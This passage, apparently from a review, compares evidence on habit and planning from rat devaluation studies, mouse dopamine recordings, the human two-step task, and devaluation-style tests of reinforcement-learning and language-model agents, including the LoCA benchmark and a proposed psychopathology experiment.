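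A statistical comparison also strongly favoured models with action sequences over models that combined planning with stored values for single actions. This is good evidence that people form short sequences in this task, although the sample was small. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that their results do not rule out additional model-free control, or show whether people choose the sequences by planning or by using stored values.

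That uncertainty matters for devaluation. Suppose the rat has learned to press the lever and walk to the tray as a single unit, which it chooses because it leads to food. Making the food repulsive should then stop the rat from starting the sequence. The sequence account can explain continued pressing if the rat no longer evaluates the food separately from the sequence, or if it stores a value for the whole sequence. In the second case, the account still relies on stored values, but for sequences instead of single actions.

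The table compares the three accounts in their simplest forms. Devaluation is the least useful of these tests for choosing between them.

| Habit comes from | Outcome devalued, with no feedback | Same repetition, less reward | Unexpected situation halfway through a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Response continues | Weaker habit | Action with the highest stored value there |
| Repetition alone | Response continues | Equally strong habit | Action performed most often there |
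| Action sequences | Response continues if the animal does not re-evaluate the sequence | Depends on how the animal chooses sequences | Next action in the sequence |

### Dopamine signals that do not track value

The best biological evidence for value-free learning comes from mice. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for a prediction error about the animal's own behaviour:

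Action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the animal's past behaviour predicted it

If a sound has led a mouse to go left 90% of the time, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the mouse goes left after an unfamiliar sound that predicts left and right equally, the error is 0.5. The amount of reward the mouse receives doesn't affect the error.

The mice heard a mixture of tones and had to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back, and in the ventral striatum, at the bottom. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responses to rewards resembled a reward prediction error. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and did not respond reliably to unexpectedly large or small rewards.

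The signal in the tail behaved as an action prediction error should. It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mice were making a familiar movement.

To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that choice. The stimulation did not push them to one side on individual trials, and in a separate test they neither sought nor avoided it. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice did not produce the bias. These results make the bias hard to explain as an effect of reward or of directly triggering movement.

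Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model also shows how the two kinds of learning could work together. A value-free controller could not learn the task alone, because it only strengthened its initial random choices. A value-based controller could learn it, and adding the value-free one made learning faster. Similarly, inhibiting neurons in the tail had little effect on the mice early in training, but consistently affected their choices once they were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

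These results strongly support the idea that repetition can train a response through a signal that does not carry value. They don't show that the trained response is a habit, because Greenstreet and colleagues did not report a devaluation test. They also recorded from a different part of the striatum than the dorsolateral region, which earlier lesion studies had linked to habit. They suggest that movement-related dopamine in the dorsolateral region may work in the same way, but this remains to be tested.

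A dopamine signal about something without value is not necessarily a sign of habit learning either. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also reflected errors in predicting neutral cues, before the animals had any reason to care about them. A planner needs to learn which neutral event follows another to build its model. To link a signal to habit, researchers therefore have to show what the animal learns from it. Greenstreet and colleagues did this with their stimulation experiment, which showed that the signal strengthens a particular response to a particular sound.

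A more direct test would be to give mice a different drink at each port, train them until they were experts, and then devalue one drink. If the associations in the tail are habits, the mice should keep choosing the port with the devalued drink when its sound plays, and inhibiting the tail should make them do so less often. But training with two different outcomes tends to keep animals goal-directed, so the mice might not form a habit.

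## Inferring planning from choices in the two-step task

A devaluation test usually changes an outcome's value only once. In the two-step task, values change a little on every trial, so researchers can look for planning in hundreds of choices by the same person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, and many human studies have used it since.

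### How the task works

On each trial, a person first chooses between two unfamiliar Tibetan characters, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and choosing B does the reverse. Each screen then offers a choice between two more options, each of which sometimes pays money. The links between characters and screens stay fixed, but each option's chance of paying drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

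The most informative trials are those on which the less likely screen appears, which researchers call a rare transition. Suppose a woman chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner would raise its stored value for A, because choosing A ended in a win, and would tend to choose A again. A planner would learn that the blue screen is worth reaching, and B is the usual way to reach it. If blue is now worth 0.8 and pink 0.2, the planner values the two characters as follows:

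Value of A = (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38

Value of B = (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62

The planner therefore tends to switch to B. If the woman had reached the blue screen by choosing B, both learners would have tended to repeat her choice, so the trial would not have distinguished them.

The table gives made-up figures for how often each kind of learner might repeat its first choice.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Planner | Equal mixture |
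|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Common transition, no reward | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Rare transition, reward | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 55% | 75% | 65% |

A reward makes the model-free learner 20 percentage points more likely to repeat its choice, whichever transition came before it. For the planner, a reward adds 20 points after a common transition and subtracts 20 after a rare one. Researchers call this difference a reward-by-transition interaction:

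Interaction = (common, reward − common, no reward) − (rare, reward − rare, no reward)

The interaction is 0 for the model-free learner, 40 points for the planner and 20 for the mixture. Researchers usually treat it as a sign of planning, and an overall tendency to repeat rewarded choices as a sign of model-free learning.

This analysis considers only the previous trial. To use the whole history of choices and rewards, researchers fit a model that combines the two kinds of value:

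Combined value = w × planner's value + (1 − w) × stored value

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. Suppose the woman's stored values are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. If w is 0.39, the combined values are about 0.58 for A and 0.49 for B, so she will probably choose A again. If w is 0.7, they are about 0.48 and 0.55, and she will probably switch. Researchers estimate the weight that best fits a person's choices, along with other quantities such as how fast the person learns.

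### The original result

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. As a group, they tended to repeat rewarded choices but also showed the interaction (p < 0.0001 for each effect). The overall effect of reward was clear in 14 people and the interaction in 10, including 7 who showed both. The median weight on planning was 0.39, and the middle half of the group ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

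The researchers also scanned people's brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected model-based predictions as well as model-free prediction errors, although the researchers had expected only the latter. The model-based effect was stronger in people whose choices showed more planning. The behaviour fits a mixture of two ways of calculating value, but the scans provided no evidence that the brain keeps them separate in this region.

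### Planning scores and devaluation

If habits come from model-free control, people who plan little in the two-step task should also tend to fail a devaluation test. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this online in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In their first experiment, 90 people played two simplified versions of the task, one for gold coins and one for silver, with the trials mixed together. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent.

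After 200 trials, people learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so any more of those coins would be worthless. They then had ten chances to respond in each game, without seeing the results. The devaluation score was the number of responses for the valuable coin minus the number for the worthless one. Someone who always responded for the valuable coin and never for the other scored 10, and someone who responded equally often for both scored 0.

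People whose planning score was one standard deviation higher scored about 1.3 points higher on the devaluation test (p = 0.004). The reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.30, so planning scores accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in devaluation scores. The model-free score made little difference (0.18 points, p = 0.67).

The colour of the screen's border showed which coin was available, so people could have passed this test without using what they had learned about the choices. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people, in which one first-step choice usually led to gold and the other to silver. To make people prefer the coin that would be devalued, they set its chance of a payout at 90%, and the other coin's at 10%, for 50 trials before devaluation. After devaluation, people had to switch to the other choice to get valuable coins. The planning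 score again predicted who did this (p = 0.0002), and the model-free score did not (p = 0.70).

In both experiments, the researchers also measured the planning effect as the size of the reward-by-transition interaction in a logistic regression. The table shows how this effect varied with people's sensitivity to devaluation.

| Experiment | People | Planning effect at average devaluation sensitivity | Planning effect one standard deviation above average |
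|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 95 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The two tests therefore seem to measure something in common, which could be planning but could also be attention or effort, since a distracted person might do badly on both. Gillan and colleagues checked how often people had failed a quiz on the instructions, and whether they still collected the worthless coins when they were free to take any coins. Neither measure accounted for the link between the tests. However, a quiz taken before the game is a poor measure of how carefully someone plays it.

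The correlation is also much too weak to diagnose habit in one person from a low planning score. It does not show that model-free learning produces habits either, because people who relied more on past rewards were no less sensitive to devaluation. Those who failed the devaluation test planned less than those who passed.

If the weight measures habit, practice should also shift it, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the task had little effect. This is only modest evidence against the link with habit, because the drifting rewards give people a reason to keep planning.

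### Habits that look like planning

A high planning score can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean better performance. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated learners with different strategies. In the original task, planners won on 55.7% of trials and model-free learners on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning brought no advantage. People who plan in this task may therefore be making an extra effort without winning more often.

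Researchers can give planners a bigger advantage by making the task more predictable, which is particularly useful with animals. In a version that Akam and his colleagues simulated, each character led to its usual screen 80% of the time and each screen had only one option. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planners were rewarded on 64.9% of trials and model-free learners on 59.4%. But even the simple model-free learner showed the reward-by-transition interaction.

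It did so because of what it preferred before the trial. Suppose pink is the screen that currently pays well, so A is the better choice. Choosing A produces either a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one on 80% of trials, while choosing B does so on only 20%. A planner tends to repeat its choice after either of these results. A model-free learner is more likely to get them when it has chosen A, which it usually does when it already strongly prefers A. That preference also makes it likely to choose A again, so it tends to repeat its choice after the same results as a planner, although it ignores the transition.

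The effect is tiny in the original task, but *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that fairly small design changes can make a purely model-free learner produce the interaction.

Another strategy is to treat the last result as a cue. A learner could follow four fixed rules:

- After a win on pink, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After a loss on pink, choose B.
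- After a loss on blue, choose A.

These rules produce a strong interaction, but they are only stimulus–response associations.

A more sophisticated learner could use its recent wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently more likely to lead to a reward, and always make the same choice for a given answer. In the simulations, this learner won about as often as the planner and made very similar choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, but real experiments usually provide far fewer trials.

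These strategies are less of a concern in short studies of people. Participants typically complete about 200 trials after hearing how the task works, so they have a reason to plan and little time to discover a shortcut. Animals often train for much longer, as do people in some studies. After a lot of practice, doing a demanding second task at the same time no longer reduces people's apparent planning. Akam and his colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with fixed responses. If so, overtraining led to a kind of habit that produces a high planning score.

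An agent that uses the successor representation, which stores predictions of what follows each choice, can also get a high planning score because the links between characters and screens stay fixed.

### Planners who look model-free

A planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look partly model-free. Suppose the woman who reached the blue screen from A doesn't believe the links are fixed. After this surprise, she thinks A now leads to blue 80% of the time. With blue worth 0.8 and pink 0.2, she values A at (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. She still values B at 0.62, so she chooses A again. Researchers using the usual analysis would count this as evidence of model-free learning, even though she chose by planning.

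Akam and colleagues simulated planners of this kind. When the planners quickly revised their beliefs about the links, the overall effect of reward was larger than the reward-by-transition interaction.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that many participants misunderstand the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they reached this view. In an earlier experiment, they had found negative effects of reward that neither planning nor model-free learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave physical causes for events, including the rare transitions. People who heard the story behaved much more like pure planners, with little or no sign of model-free learning.

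A 2018 poster with the same title lists 45 participants, 21 in a version about magic carpets and 24 in one about spaceships. The groups were small, but Feher da Silva and Hare also found signs of misunderstanding when they reanalysed data from earlier studies. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude that planning in the task depends mainly on knowing how it works.

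Besides correcting mistakes, the story may have made planning easier or encouraged people to try it. If so, people given the abstract instructions might really have relied on model-free learning. The results don't settle how much each explanation contributes, but they make it unsafe to treat the usual mixture as a measurement of two systems in the brain, especially since people who plan whole sequences of actions can also look partly model-free.

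People can also get a low planning score even though they have learned the links. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, people had to move a cursor down the screen to reveal where their first choice had led. They could save time by heading for the place where they expected the next symbol to appear. Their cursor movements showed that they knew the links even when their choices showed no planning.

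### Do people plan more when planning pays?

If planning takes effort, people should plan more when planning brings more reward. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter*, using a version of the task without rare transitions. On each trial, people saw one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always went to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the number of points on each planet drifted over time.

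Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and finds a lot of points there. If the second pair appears next, a planner will choose the ship that goes to the red planet. A model-free learner has learned only about the ship it took, so the points don't change its preference between the two new ships. Planning is therefore more useful when the pairs alternate than when the same pair keeps returning.

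For the first 125 trials, the pair changed on 80% of trials for one group and stayed the same on 80% for the other. Both groups then did the same 125-trial test, in which the pair changed on half of the trials. Among the 140 students in the analysis, the average weight on planning in the test was 0.79 for the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 for the other, a fairly small difference (d = 0.4, one-sided p < 0.01).

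A more direct analysis of the choices did not confirm it. After a good or bad result, the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they returned to the same planet, whether or not the pair had changed. The fitted model uses more of each person's history, so it may have captured a difference that the simpler analysis missed. But the weight it estimates depends on assumptions about how people learn, and the students with more repetition had also become more inclined to repeat a choice regardless of reward.

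The students also had little incentive to plan. They received no money for their points, and in the researchers' simulations, the correlation between the planning weight and total points was only 0.17 when pairs changed often and close to zero when they repeated. The experiment gives some evidence that people learn when planning is worthwhile, but it needs repeating with larger rewards. Held and colleagues also acknowledge that people might have transferred what they learned from one pair to the other without thinking ahead.

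### Controls for the two-step task

Before collecting data, researchers should simulate different strategies in the exact version of the task they will use. The simulations should include model-free learners, learners that follow fixed rules and planners with mistaken beliefs. If a learner that doesn't plan gets a high planning score, the researchers need to change the task or the analysis.

One correction is to include in the regression whether the person's previous choice was the better one. Akam and colleagues found in simulations that this removed the false interaction caused by existing preferences. When the chances of reward drifted instead of swapping, they also had to account for how much better the choice was. The correction may require more data, because making the better choice is correlated with the interaction.

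Researchers should also look back over several trials, because a learner that follows the four rules responds only to the last trial, whereas the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually. To make fixed responses less useful, the experimenter can occasionally swap the links between characters and screens, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The rule "choose B when blue often gives rewards" stops working once B usually leads to pink. Swapping the links does not rule out a learner that uses the successor representation, which can learn the new links by making the first choice again.

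When researchers compare patients with healthy people, a difference in how well they understand the task could look like a difference in planning. To guard against misunderstanding, *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, used the magic-carpet story, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials. It would also help to ask people after the task which character usually led to which screen, and whether they thought the links had changed.

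Researchers who want to draw conclusions about habit should add a devaluation test of the same choices, as Gillan and colleagues did in their second experiment. If a person with a low planning score stops choosing a character once the coins it leads to become worthless, it would be wrong to call their earlier choices of that character a habit.

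## Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning

Experimenters have much more control over an artificial agent than over a rat or a person. They can copy the agent, stop it from learning at any moment and inspect what it has stored. Most of the agents in this section are neural networks, which store what they learn in adjustable numbers called weights.

### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

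Suppose an agent learns to cross a maze to a room with a reward of 4, ignoring another room with a reward of 2. The experimenter then cuts the larger reward to 1 and places the agent in that room until it has learned the new reward. The agent doesn't travel the full route during this phase, so it can't learn from practice that the route has become a bad choice. The experimenter then returns the agent to the start. If the agent combines what it knew about the maze with the new reward, it should go to the other room.

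The test shows little if the agent can learn from the rewards it receives during the test. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), for example, describes an omission test in which an artificial agent is first trained to choose between pressing a lever, which has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1, and leisure, which always gives 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing gives nothing and leisure has a 50% chance of giving 1.1. The test then measures how often the agent still presses. This is a reasonable model of omission experiments with animals, but a model-free agent could also learn to stop pressing over 750 trials.

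In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) stop all learning during evaluation by freezing the agent's weights, its model of the environment and its replay buffer, a store of past experiences reused for training. Some networks can track recent rewards in their activity even when their weights are frozen. With these networks, the experimenter should hide the test rewards from the agent or count only its first choice.

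A control agent would also help. The experimenter could copy the trained agent and give the copy the same amount of time in the room, but with the reward still at 4. If both agents later avoid the room, the cause is probably the confinement rather than the lower reward.

### The LoCA test

The closest existing test is local change adaptation (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*. The environment has two endpoints, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it.

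| Phase | Where the agent trains | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole environment | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only the zone around T1 | 1 | 2, but out of reach |
| 3 | The whole environment | 1 | 2 |

The simplest environment was a grid of 25 by 4 squares, with a discount factor of 0.97 per step. For an agent 12 steps from each endpoint, T1 is initially worth about 2.8 (4 × 0.97¹²) and T2 about 1.4. After the change, T1 is worth about 0.7, so the agent should go to T2. In phase 2, a model-free agent lowers its stored values inside the zone, but it never crosses the boundary, so its values outside stay the same.

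At regular intervals in phase 3, van Seijen and colleagues paused training, started the agent roughly midway between the endpoints and recorded the fraction of runs, f, that reached T2 in time. They combined these fractions into a score:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × training steps between tests

If the tests are 1,000 steps apart and the fractions are 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent that always goes to T2 from the first test onwards scores 0. The table compares this score, in thousands of steps, with the regret of agents that learned the final task from scratch.

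| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (model-free) | 68.3 | 39.5 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Planner that updates all values | 7.3 | 0 |
| The same planner, learning its model a tenth as fast | 78.8 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |

The slow planner took longer than Q-learning to learn the task from scratch, but it scored 0 on LoCA. So how quickly an agent learns a single task is poor evidence of whether it plans.

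A learned model can also depend on the agent's old goal. Van Seijen and colleagues tested models that predicted where the agent would be one, two or five steps after an action, assuming it then behaved as usual. Five-step predictions gave a lower regret from scratch than one-step predictions (34.5 versus 43.0), but a much higher LoCA regret (34.8 versus 1.7). The agent had usually gone to T1 in phase 1, so the longer predictions were unreliable for predicting what would happen if it headed for T2.

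The successor representation should have the same weakness. It can explain the results of ordinary devaluation experiments, as *Predictive representations* (2024) points out, but LoCA is more demanding because the best route after the change is one the agent has rarely taken.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, an agent that plays Atari games by searching a learned model. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, MuZero's lowest LoCA regret was 2.2, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, but not as well as a perfect planner would. The researchers suspected that MuZero's model, too, depended on its usual behaviour.

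### Agents with learned world models

A LoCA regret above 0 is hard to interpret, because by phase 3 the agent is practising the full route again and even a model-free agent can relearn it. Wan and colleagues therefore test the agent during phase 2, from starting points across the whole environment, and record a pass or a fail. To pass, an agent must earn close to the maximum reward in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it never learned the original task, they give no verdict. Phase 3 is then an optional check, much like the reacquisition test for rats. An agent that still does badly there may be unable to learn any new reward.

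Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that did about equally well in phase 1. The only one that passed predicted a single step ahead and updated the values of randomly chosen states. A planner that updated only the current state's value failed because it spent phase 2 inside the zone and never revised the values of states outside it. A planner that predicted two steps ahead also failed.

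Sarsa also failed, but it earned more than the two failed planners. It kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The experimenter therefore has to look at where an agent goes as well as how much it earns.

The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a world model from images and use it to choose or practise actions. Each controlled a jointed arm and earned rewards by keeping its tip on one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed after the change.

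To find out why an artificial agent failed, the experimenter can check what rewards it predicts. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) did this with DreamerV2 in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. With a large replay buffer, which mixed old experiences of a reward of 4 at T1 with new experiences of a reward of 1, the agent predicted about 2.5 there. If it still predicted 2 at T2, going to T1 was the sensible choice given these predictions. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2. Both failures could have come from false predictions, so neither is good evidence of habit.

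Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the replay buffer so that each new experience replaced only an old one from a similar state. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) instead used agents that predicted rewards separately for different parts of the environment. When these agents met an unfamiliar reward, they discarded old experience only from the part where it occurred. They adapted faster, and also passed when the rewards were noisy and the zone around T1 became slippery.

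These results give reason to doubt that a built-in planner makes an agent goal-directed in practice, because agents with the same planner passed or failed depending on how they stored old experience. However, the successful agents had features designed for this kind of change, so they may not adapt as well to other kinds.

Choosing an agent's settings by its test results can also exaggerate how adaptable it is. For some of their agents, Wan and colleagues chose the settings that worked best in phase 2, which makes a failure more convincing but a pass less so. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that such tuning can give an agent information it would not have if it had only one life.

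An agent can also pass the test without planning at the moment of choice. PlaNet plans at that moment, but Dreamer plans in the background. It uses its model to generate imagined experience, trains its responses on that experience, and produces the trained response when it acts. An experimenter could distinguish the two by letting both agents update their models after the reward changed, but preventing Dreamer from training on imagined experience. PlaNet should then switch to T2, while Dreamer should keep going to T1.

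### Recent tests of related abilities

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how agents with world models respond to changes other than a devalued outcome. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), DreamerV2 failed to use a new shortcut because its model still predicted that the lava there would harm it. The longer route still worked, so the agent never tried the shortcut and never corrected its model. Similarly, people in the contingency experiments who never stopped pressing would not have discovered the free coins.

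*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent that monitors its own prediction errors and discards old experience when the environment starts to behave differently. Old experience can still be useful, and *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that how much to keep depends on the size of the change and how it unfolds over time. Both studies let the agent keep training after the change, so they measure how well it recovers with practice.

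Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) changed the goal instead in *Latent learning*, which was modelled on Tolman's experiments with rats. Rats that had explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty could later go straight to the food or water when they needed it. The artificial agents learned to find objects in mazes with 20 objects each, 15 of which served as goals during training. The agents often passed the other five but never had to go to them.

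The agents reached the familiar goals well but did much worse when the experimenters asked for one of the other five objects. Their training also required them to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not ignored these objects. The agents did significantly better when the experimenters gave them a memory of a relevant past episode, but still much worse than with familiar goals.

An agent can therefore pursue many goals and still make little use of what it has seen along the way. Supplying the right memory also made the task easier for the agent, since a rat has to find the relevant memory itself.

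### Planning in model-free agents

PlaNet and DreamerV2 could fail even though they had built-in models. However, an agent without a built-in model can behave as if it plans. Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one moment to the next. In the two-step task, the network's choices showed the pattern that researchers usually treat as a sign of planning.

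This is possible because the network can learn in two ways. Model-free training slowly adjusts its weights over many rounds of the task. Within a round, its activity can store information about recent choices and rewards, so its choices can change even when its weights are frozen. Researchers call this meta-learning because the slow training produces a faster way of learning.

The result shows that a model-free training method does not guarantee model-free choices, but it doesn't show that the network planned. If the links between choices and screens stay the same in every round, the network could learn fixed rules like those Akam and colleagues simulated.

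In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for stronger evidence of planning inside a model-free agent, which had no explicit world model. The agent had trained for 250 million steps and played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers used to look for information in a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own movements. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network seemed to have computed where the agent and the boxes would go. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the agent sometimes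 replaced a route that would not work.

A probe can find information that a network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the agent's representations of its plans, and found that they could make it form and carry out different ones. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a pattern of choices, because it shows that the representations affect what the agent does. But they tested one kind of agent, in a game where the whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance.

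Planning alone also doesn't meet the desire condition for goal-directed action. The Sokoban agent always had the same goal. If an experimenter made one kind of target worthless without letting the agent find out, the agent would presumably keep planning routes to that target. For a fair devaluation test, the experimenter could first let the agent learn the target's new value on tiny boards where a box is already next to it. They would then freeze the agent's weights and test it on full puzzles containing both kinds of target.

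### Agents trained on many devaluations

An agent that has experienced many devaluations during training is particularly hard to judge. Suppose the left route leads to gold and the right route to silver, and in each round a red light beside one of the metals means that it is now worthless. After thousands of rounds, the agent might learn to go right when the light is beside gold and left when it is beside silver. It would then pass a devaluation test on the first try, with its weights frozen, by using stimulus–response associations.

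*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for artificial agents. The paper notes that the task is simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about which one the agent uses.

The experimenter could expose the rules by swapping the two metals and letting the agent see each in its new place, without travelling the routes. Gold is now on the right. If the red light appears beside gold, the old rule still sends the agent right, to the worthless metal. An agent that knows where each route leads should go left. They could also introduce a metal that had never lost its value during training.

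However, the agent might also have experienced swaps in training and learned more complicated rules to deal with them. As the range of changes grows, the rules have to account for where each route leads and what each result is worth. Eventually they contain much of the information that a model would.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They show that an agent that is good enough at a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An example of such a goal is bringing the environment into a particular state. The theorem makes several assumptions:

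- The agent can observe the complete state of the environment.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly.
- Its performance falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed limit, across a large set of goals.

Richens and colleagues also derive ways to recover the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a lever gives food on 70% of presses. Before pressing it ten times, the agent has to bet on whether it will get food at most r times or more than r times. The chance of getting food at most six times is about 35%, and the chance of getting it at most seven times is about 62%. A good agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 6 and on "at most r" when r is 7. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the lever works about 70% of the time, even if the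 agent has no separate record of that number.

The theorem gives some reason to think an agent that copes with enough different goals is doing more than following a few rules. It doesn't apply to an agent that has only learned to avoid whichever of two metals has a red light beside it, because two goals aren't a diverse set. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent's model will stay accurate when the environment changes, which was the problem for DreamerV2.

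The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses the information when it chooses. An agent could simply look up its actions in a table that lists the best one for every combination of state and goal. An experimenter could recover a model of the environment from that table, even though the agent only looks up the answer. To find out whether an agent predicts outcomes as it chooses, the experimenter would have to intervene inside it, as Bush and colleagues did. For example, the experimenter could change the agent's representation of where the left route leads from silver to gold, while leaving the goal and everything the agent sees unchanged. If the goal is silver and the agent relies on that representation to choose, it should stop going left.

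## Testing language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text includes explanations of goals and habits, and probably reports of many of the experiments described so far. If a language model keeps responding for a devalued outcome, it may have formed a habit, or, unlike a rat, it may be continuing the text of a habit experiment as such texts usually continue.

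A language model becomes an agent when it acts over many steps and reads the results, for example by running code or searching the web. Completing a long task shows that an agent is capable, but not whether its actions are goal-directed or habitual. Suppose a programming agent runs a set of tests after every change to the code. It may run them to find out whether the code works, or because training rewarded the command so often that finishing a change now triggers it. Either way, the agent catches its mistakes and completes the task. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by making the test results useless. If the agent learns that the tests belong to an old version of the program and still runs them after every change, habit becomes more likely.

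Two models can also do the same task in different ways. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) looked inside models for planning, meaning choosing a later word in advance and writing towards it. Earlier work had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, planned this way when writing poems. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, improvised one word at a time on the same task. On programming problems, it switched between planning and improvising, even when the problems were similar.

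### Ruling out extrapolation from text

Marc-André Schulz and Pauline Scheuber, in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose two ways to check whether a human-like result is just extrapolation from training text. They tried one on a published study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, then lower after reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes.

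The published result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state or was only continuing the text, because either would produce the same answers. Researchers could use the same check in a habit experiment by asking other models to predict how often a person or a language model would respond for the devalued outcome. If those models failed to predict a result that recurred in repeated runs, the result would at least need another explanation.

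These forecasts work only when the experimenter produces the behaviour with text that other models can read. Further training changes the model's weights, so the second check uses a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, given the training history or the training examples to read. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the training was enough to produce the result; if it behaves differently, the training did something that the description did not. The experimenter first has to show that the copy can use such a description in some other task, since a small model may be unable to.

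Starting a new conversation helps to show where a response comes from. If a model keeps responding for a worthless outcome in one conversation but stops in a new one, the earlier text was sustaining the behaviour. If it continues in the new conversation, the response must be stored in the weights or in notes that the agent reads at the start of each conversation.

Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text ruled out extrapolation with a test.

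### A proposed devaluation experiment

Schulz and Scheuber also describe a devaluation experiment for artificial agents. They want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and strong habit, which studies of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have not settled. The experiment is a proposal, and they have not run it. It would go as follows:

1. Train an agent to respond to cues for rewards. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
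2. Devalue one outcome. Either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless.
3. Test both copies without feedback.
4. Check whether they know which response earns which outcome.
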